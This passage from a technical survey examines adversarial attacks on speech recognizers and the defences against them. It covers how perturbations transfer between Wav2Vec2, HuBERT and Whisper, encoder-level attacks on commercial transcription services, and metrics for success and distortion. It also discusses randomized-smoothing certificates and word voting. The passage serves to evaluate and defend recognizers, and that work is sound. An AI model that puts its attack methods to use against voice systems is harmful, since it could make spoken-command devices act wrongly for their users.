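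Attacks transfer less consistently between unrelated models. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech in which a language model predicts the speaker's next words and a generator uses the prediction to produce three seconds of perturbation. The strongest version of the generator trained on Wav2Vec2 raised that model's WER from 2% to 36%. The same version produced a WER of 19% on HuBERT. Generators trained on HuBERT transferred less well to Wav2Vec2, producing WERs between 4% and 12%.

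Attacks of this kind barely affected Whisper's small model, whose WER stayed close to its normal 4%. *Hearing the Unspoken* suggests that Whisper's autoregressive decoder can use the surrounding words to correct damaged sounds. But Whisper was also trained on far more transcribed speech and takes a spectrogram as input instead of the raw waveform. The experiment changes all three at once, so it doesn't show that the decoder is responsible.

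In the other direction, attacks did transfer between the two types. Liao and colleagues made adversarial speech with Whisper's small model, and it also worked on other Whisper models and on CTC versions of HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Their attacks may transfer more easily because their method changes the features of a self-supervised speech encoder before turning them back into sound, and HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 probably rely on similar features.

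Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attack the front end of a recognizer. A speech tokenizer converts audio into a series of features or discrete symbols that a language model can process. Their attack doesn't use a transcript or a decoder's loss. It changes the recording so that the outputs of several encoders point away from their outputs for the original:

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{CosSim}\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

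The encoders $f_k$ include a speech tokenizer, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, and the loss also covers a standard set of audio features. Other terms in the loss keep the perturbation small and hide it under louder sounds, as in the attack on Lingvo.

Zhang and colleagues report strong transfer across nine recognizers. Two appear to be proxies, which leaves four open models and three commercial services, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe. One of the open models, Qwen3-ASR, uses a language model to generate its transcript one token at a time, so this way of generating text doesn't reliably protect a recognizer from transferred attacks. An attacker who damages the encoder's output leaves the decoder little correct information to work from.

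They also looked for perturbation directions that the encoders share. On 30 recordings, the most important shared direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared part removed. This is some of the evidence for common weaknesses that Olivier and colleagues lacked. But HuBERT was one of the encoders used to find the direction, so the result doesn't show that an unseen recognizer has the same weakness.

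Developers can train a fine-tuned recognizer to resist attacks made on its public base model. The defence from Nafez and colleagues includes adversarial examples from the base model in the fine-tuning data, and it reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. An attacker who knows the defence can fine-tune a proxy in the same way, using different data. Examples made on such a proxy still transferred well to recognizers trained with an early version of the defence, so the researchers added training examples made with gradients from both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

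## Measuring success, distortion and robustness

The success rate of an attack on a sequence decoder depends on how researchers score near misses, such as a transcript with one wrong word. It also depends on how much distortion they allow and how they measure it.

### Six scores for one output

Suppose someone says "please remember to water my plants today" (40 characters). The attacker wants the recognizer to output "open the door now" (17 characters), but it outputs "open a door now". Turning "the" into "a" takes one word substitution or three character edits.

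| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the texts differ | failure |
| Word-level targeted success | 1 − 1/4 | 75% |
| Character similarity, divided by the target's length | 1 − 3/17 | 82% |
| Character similarity, divided by the original's length | 1 − 3/40 | 92.5% |
| Keyword "door" | present | success |
| Untargeted WER, against the original | 7/7 | 100% |

The two character similarities count the same three errors and differ only in what they divide by. For the 89.25% similarity in their black-box attack on DeepSpeech, Taori and colleagues divided by the original's length, measured as the length of DeepSpeech's transcript of the unaltered clip. With a mean edit distance of 2.3, that score implies that these transcripts had roughly 21 characters. A target of two five-letter words and a space has 11 characters, so dividing by the target's length would give about 79%.

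Dividing by a longer text also raises the score that an attacker gets by chance. If the 80–85% character difference that Olivier and colleagues measured between random sentences also holds for short phrases, an unrelated phrase is about nine edits from an 11-character target. Dividing those edits by 11 gives a similarity of 18%, but dividing by 21 gives 57%. An empty transcript would score 48% with the longer divisor. The result of 89.25% is still well above chance, but scores are only informative above around 50 or 60%.

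Taori and colleagues argue that a transcript that nearly matches the target can count as a success because people and speech recognizers tolerate typos. Whether it should count depends on how the transcript is used. A program that looks for the exact command "open the door" would ignore "open a door now", while one that looks for the words "open" and "door" would act on it.

### Error rates above 100%

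The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% when a transcript contains extra words. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports a WER of 121% for untargeted recordings made on one recognizer and tested on another. In a targeted test between two recognizers, the WER measured against the attacker's sentence was 108%, worse than the 100% an empty transcript would score.

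A few very long outputs can dominate an average. Suppose nine of ten equally long recordings produce perfect transcripts and the tenth has a WER of 1,000%. The average is 100%, the same as if the recognizer had returned nothing for all ten. Capping each recording's WER at 100% lowers the average to 10% but hides how much extra text the recognizer produced. Only some papers use this cap, so two averages near 100% can describe very different results.

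If an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the transcript has at least one wrong letter, the recognizer's ordinary mistakes also count as successes. Lingvo transcribed 58.6% of unaltered recordings perfectly, so an attack that changed nothing would succeed on the other 41.4%. The increase in word error rate (WER) is more informative because it subtracts the errors the recognizer makes on unaltered recordings.

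### Peak level and signal-to-noise ratio

Carlini and Wagner report the perturbation's peak level, while many later papers report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$dB_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}\qquad\qquad \text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The two measures can differ widely. For example, a four-second recording might have 64,000 samples and a peak eight times its average (root-mean-square) level. A perturbation that changes samples by a tenth of the recording's peak has a peak level of −20 dB relative to the recording, whether it changes one sample or all of them. The SNR, however, is 50 dB if it changes one sample and only 2 dB if it changes them all.

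Converting a peak level to an SNR requires the ratio of peak to average level for both the recording and the perturbation. If the ratio is eight for the recording and two for the perturbation, a peak level of −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of 19 dB. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, describe Carlini and Wagner's results as SNRs between 30 and 40 dB, but the published −31 and −38 dB are peak levels. When Olivier and Raj ran the attack on an undefended version of DeepSpeech 2, the SNR was 27 dB.

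### Correlation makes noise look small

Taori and colleagues report the correlation between the original and adversarial waveforms. If the noise is uncorrelated with the recording, and both average to zero, the correlation ρ depends only on the SNR:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10^{-\text{SNR}/10}}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Their correlation of 94.6% then corresponds to an SNR of about 9 dB, and the 99.9% they list for Carlini and Wagner's attack to about 27 dB. The noise in the first case has almost 60 times as much energy relative to the recording, although the two percentages differ by only 5.3 points. As a rough guide, *Recent improvements of ASR models* puts acceptable noise at an SNR of 20 dB and imperceptible noise at 30 to 40 dB.

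These conversions are approximate, because an optimized perturbation may be correlated with the speech. Correlation also doesn't depend on volume, so a recording played twice as loud has a 100% correlation with the original.

### What listeners and readers notice

The SNR weights all frequencies equally, so the high-pitched noise from Taori and colleagues' attack is probably less noticeable than 9 dB suggests. The SNR also doesn't measure the benefit of masking, which the attack on Lingvo used. Olivier and Raj point out that masking makes the noise harder for people to hear but doesn't reduce the amount an attack needs. In *Recent improvements of ASR models*, the SNRs with and without masking differed by at most 3 dB. A masking threshold is closer to what people hear, but it depends on a model of hearing, so researchers still need listeners to check the result.

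For images, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so it depends on the size of the image. When Yuan and colleagues attacked a text recognizer and an image classifier, the perturbation for the recognizer had an L2 norm 1.7 times as large in the best case. But if the recognizer's images had about 3,200 pixels, compared with the classifier's 268,000 values, the typical change to each value was about 16 times as large. The change per value is closer to what a viewer might notice.

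Text has no equivalent of the SNR. Researchers can count the words or characters that changed and check whether the meaning stayed the same, but they cannot convert these measures into decibels, so they cannot compare the distortion of an attack on a translator with that of an attack on a speech recognizer.

### How noise can guarantee a label

A robustness guarantee, or certificate, rules out every successful perturbation up to a given size, which a failed attack can't do. Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify a large network because it only requires running the network many times.

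The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier f gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=k\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If one label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

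$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.84 gives about 1 and p = 0.977 gives about 2. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.977, R is 0.04. Since the defender can only estimate p from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applied randomized smoothing to a classifier of one-second spoken commands. With σ = 0.02 and 10,000 noisy copies per recording, the classifier was correct and had some guarantee for 92.1% of recordings. The median guaranteed radius was 0.064, which is an SNR of 65.9 dB. An attack at 30 dB has an amplitude more than 60 times as large, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

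At the chosen confidence, the largest radius that can be proved with 10,000 copies is 0.064, even when every copy gets the same label. Using 100,000 copies would raise that limit by only about a fifth, even if all of them got the same label.

More noise would increase the guaranteed radius, but in one second of audio the noise has an L2 norm about 40 times that radius. To rule out every perturbation at an SNR of 30 dB with 10,000 copies, the defender would have to add noise slightly louder than the speech in a one-second clip, and about 9 dB louder in a five-second sentence.

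The recording's length also changes what a radius means. Park and colleagues got the same median radius for five-second recordings of environmental sounds, but there it corresponds to 72.9 dB. The recordings had the same average level, so one five times as long has five times the energy, and the same perturbation is 7 dB quieter relative to the recording. It also matters where the defender adds noise, because adding it to a spectrogram gives a guarantee about changes to the spectrogram, which doesn't translate directly into a guarantee about changes to the sound.

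### Voting word by word

Smoothing works when many noisy copies of an input give the same answer, which is rare for transcripts. Suppose noise leaves each word of a 20-word sentence correct with probability 0.95, independently. A majority vote over many copies would almost certainly get each word right, but the whole sentence would be correct in only 36% of copies. Olivier and Raj found even less agreement in practice, with 100 noisy copies typically giving 100 different transcripts. Noise with σ = 0.01 raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 9.7% to 27%, and a majority vote among 100 whole transcripts left it at 27%.

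Their method, sequential smoothing, takes the vote word by word instead. It uses ROVER, an older program for combining the outputs of several recognizers. ROVER lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. If three noisy copies give "open the door now", "open a door now" and "open the floor now", no transcript has a majority, but the word votes produce "open the door now". With 16 copies, voting cut the WER from 27% to 20%. Further training on noisy speech cut it more, to 11% without the vote and 9% with it.

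Olivier and Raj then attacked the defended recognizer, using white-box access and knowledge of the defence. Because the defence is random, they averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies at each step. The table gives the WER under an untargeted attack on 100 recordings, with σ = 0.02.

| Defence | No attack | SNR 35 dB | SNR 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% |
| Training on noisy speech | 13% | 46% | 83% |
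| Training, plus random noise | 19% | 35% | 64% |
| Training, random noise and word vote | 14% | 34% | 60% |

Most of the protection comes from the training and the random noise. The noise lowers accuracy on normal recordings, and the vote mainly recovers some of that loss.

The full defence also made targeted attacks louder. The SNR fell from 27 dB to 8 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was about nine times as large relative to the speech. The attacks still mostly worked, with a WER of only 6% against the attacker's sentence. Reporting success without the SNR would have missed nearly all of the defence's effect.

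### A guarantee about nearby transcripts

These results show resistance to particular attacks. Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee by reducing the transcript to a binary label, which is whether its WER against a chosen reference text s is below a chosen limit k. If the WER is below k for a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, then it stays below k for more than half of them after any perturbation with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

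The reference text comes from the recognizer's own word vote, so the guarantee doesn't mean the transcript is correct. It also allows harmful changes. If s is "turn on the alarm" and k is 30%, "turn off the alarm" is within the limit, with a WER of 25%. The guarantee covers the transcripts of the individual noisy copies, not the text that ROVER assembles from them.

Olivier and Raj didn't compute this guarantee for any recording, because it would have taken tens of thousands of runs of the recognizer per sentence. It would probably have covered only very quiet perturbations anyway. Their random noise was roughly 10 dB below the speech. At that level, if the recognizer gave the same result on all 10,000 noisy copies of a five-second recording, the guarantee would cover only perturbations at an SNR of about 49 dB or higher. The attacks in the table were louder, at 35 and 25 dB.

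*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that cuts the computation needed for such guarantees by nearly a factor of ten for image classifiers.

### A guarantee about how far the output moves

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with a method that needs only a distance between outputs, such as the number of word edits between two transcripts. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre.

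To get a guarantee, they find a distance r such that more than half of the noisy outputs would stay within r of this centre after any allowed perturbation. The smallest ball containing at least half of the altered input's noisy outputs therefore has a radius of at most r. The probabilities of this ball and the ball of radius r around the original centre add up to more than 1, so the two balls must overlap. By the triangle inequality, their centres are at most 2r apart.

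Finding the exact centre is too hard in general, so the practical version picks the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound to 3r. If r is two word edits, the guarantee allows the smoothed transcript to change by up to six edits, enough to replace a short command completely.

The distance has to be symmetric, and the WER isn't. "Stop" and "do not stop now" differ by three word edits, so the WER is 300% if "stop" is the reference and 75% if the longer text is. A defender could use the number of edits, or the larger of the two rates if that maximum also satisfies the triangle inequality at least approximately.

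Olivier and Raj fix how much the transcript may change and find a perturbation size that the recognizer is guaranteed to withstand. Center smoothing instead bounds how far the output can move under a perturbation of a given size. It doesn't guarantee that the original output was correct either. Kumar and Goldstein tested it on face detection and on models that produce images, but not on transcripts. In one series of face detection tests, which typically used 15,000 or more noisy copies of each picture, the box around a face was guaranteed to keep at least 80% overlap with the original box.

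### Voting on meanings

Another option is to group the outputs before counting votes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, call smoothing "essentially useless" when every distinct answer is its own class. They use a second language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, then count votes for each meaning. For a robot with a fixed set of actions, they count votes for each action. This could separate "turn on the alarm" from "turn off the alarm" while treating "open the door" and "open a door" as the same command.

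The result is a guarantee about the judged meaning, so it depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the judge makes some mistakes, but their proof covers only two groups of answers and a judge with the same error rate for both. They add noise only to the image, so the method doesn't yet cover changes to the words of a prompt.

A defender may only need to rule out certain outputs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes between guaranteeing that the output stays the same and guaranteeing that it isn't in a set of harmful outputs. The paper deals with tampered training data, but the distinction is just as useful for altered inputs. For example, a voice assistant can tolerate many small transcription errors as long as none of them disables the alarm.

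### Whisper with added noise

Olivier and Raj tested smoothing on Whisper's multilingual base model. The table gives the WER for normal recordings and for untargeted attacks at two noise levels.

| Added noise | No attack | SNR 40 dB | SNR 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Adding noise with σ = 0.02 reduced the WER under the stronger attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but almost tripled the WER on normal recordings. This reduces total errors only if more than about one recording in ten is adversarial. For a system that carries out spoken commands, the noise might be worthwhile even if attacks are rarer. Increasing the noise to σ = 0.03 made all three results worse.

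This experimental result is not a guarantee. Olivier and Raj don't say whether they combined several transcripts or whether the attack accounted for the added noise. An attack designed to counter the defence might do more damage. In their earlier tests on DeepSpeech 2, averaging the gradient over noisy copies raised the WER at 35 dB from 29% to 34%.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

*Recent improvements of ASR models* shows how much the choice of network can affect a comparison. Olivier and Raj ran the same version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the same settings, on four recognizers, each combining either a recurrent or a transformer encoder with either an attention decoder or CTC.

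| Encoder | Decoder | Targeted success | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | attention | 66% | 14 dB |
| Recurrent | CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer | attention | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer | CTC | 100% | 40 dB |

Switching the decoder changed the SNR by 9 dB with the recurrent encoder and by 3 dB with the transformer encoder. Switching the encoder changed it by 17 or 23 dB, depending on the decoder. A comparison between a speech recognizer and a classifier with a different network could therefore mostly measure the difference between the networks. The ranking of the networks also depended on the attack, since the transformers were easier to fool than the recurrent networks in this test but harder to fool with a standard untargeted attack.

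Using one network for both tasks, as in the ten-phrase test suggested for DeepSpeech, would avoid this problem. The recordings, the attacker's access and the number of steps or queries should also be the same for both tasks, and the decoder's settings should stay fixed within each task. Targets should come from a stated list chosen before the attack, with results reported for each target length. If there is a defence, the attacker must know about it in both tasks.

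Attacks need to be compared under the same perturbation limit, and preferably at several limits. An attack with 100% success at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB can't be ranked against one with 60% success at 40 dB, because either might have the higher success rate at 30 dB. Averaging SNR over only the successful attempts can also mislead. Suppose one attack succeeds on ten easy recordings at 45 dB and fails on ten hard ones, while a second matches it on the easy recordings and also succeeds on the hard ones at 25 dB. The second attack is better, but its average SNR looks worse, at 35 dB compared with 45 dB for the first.

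For text, researchers should report the exact-match rate and the number of edits needed to turn the output into the target, divided by the target's length. They should also report these scores for the unaltered recordings and for recordings with random noise added at the same SNR. These comparisons show how much of the result is due to chance or ordinary error. Listening tests should include unaltered recordings for the same reason.
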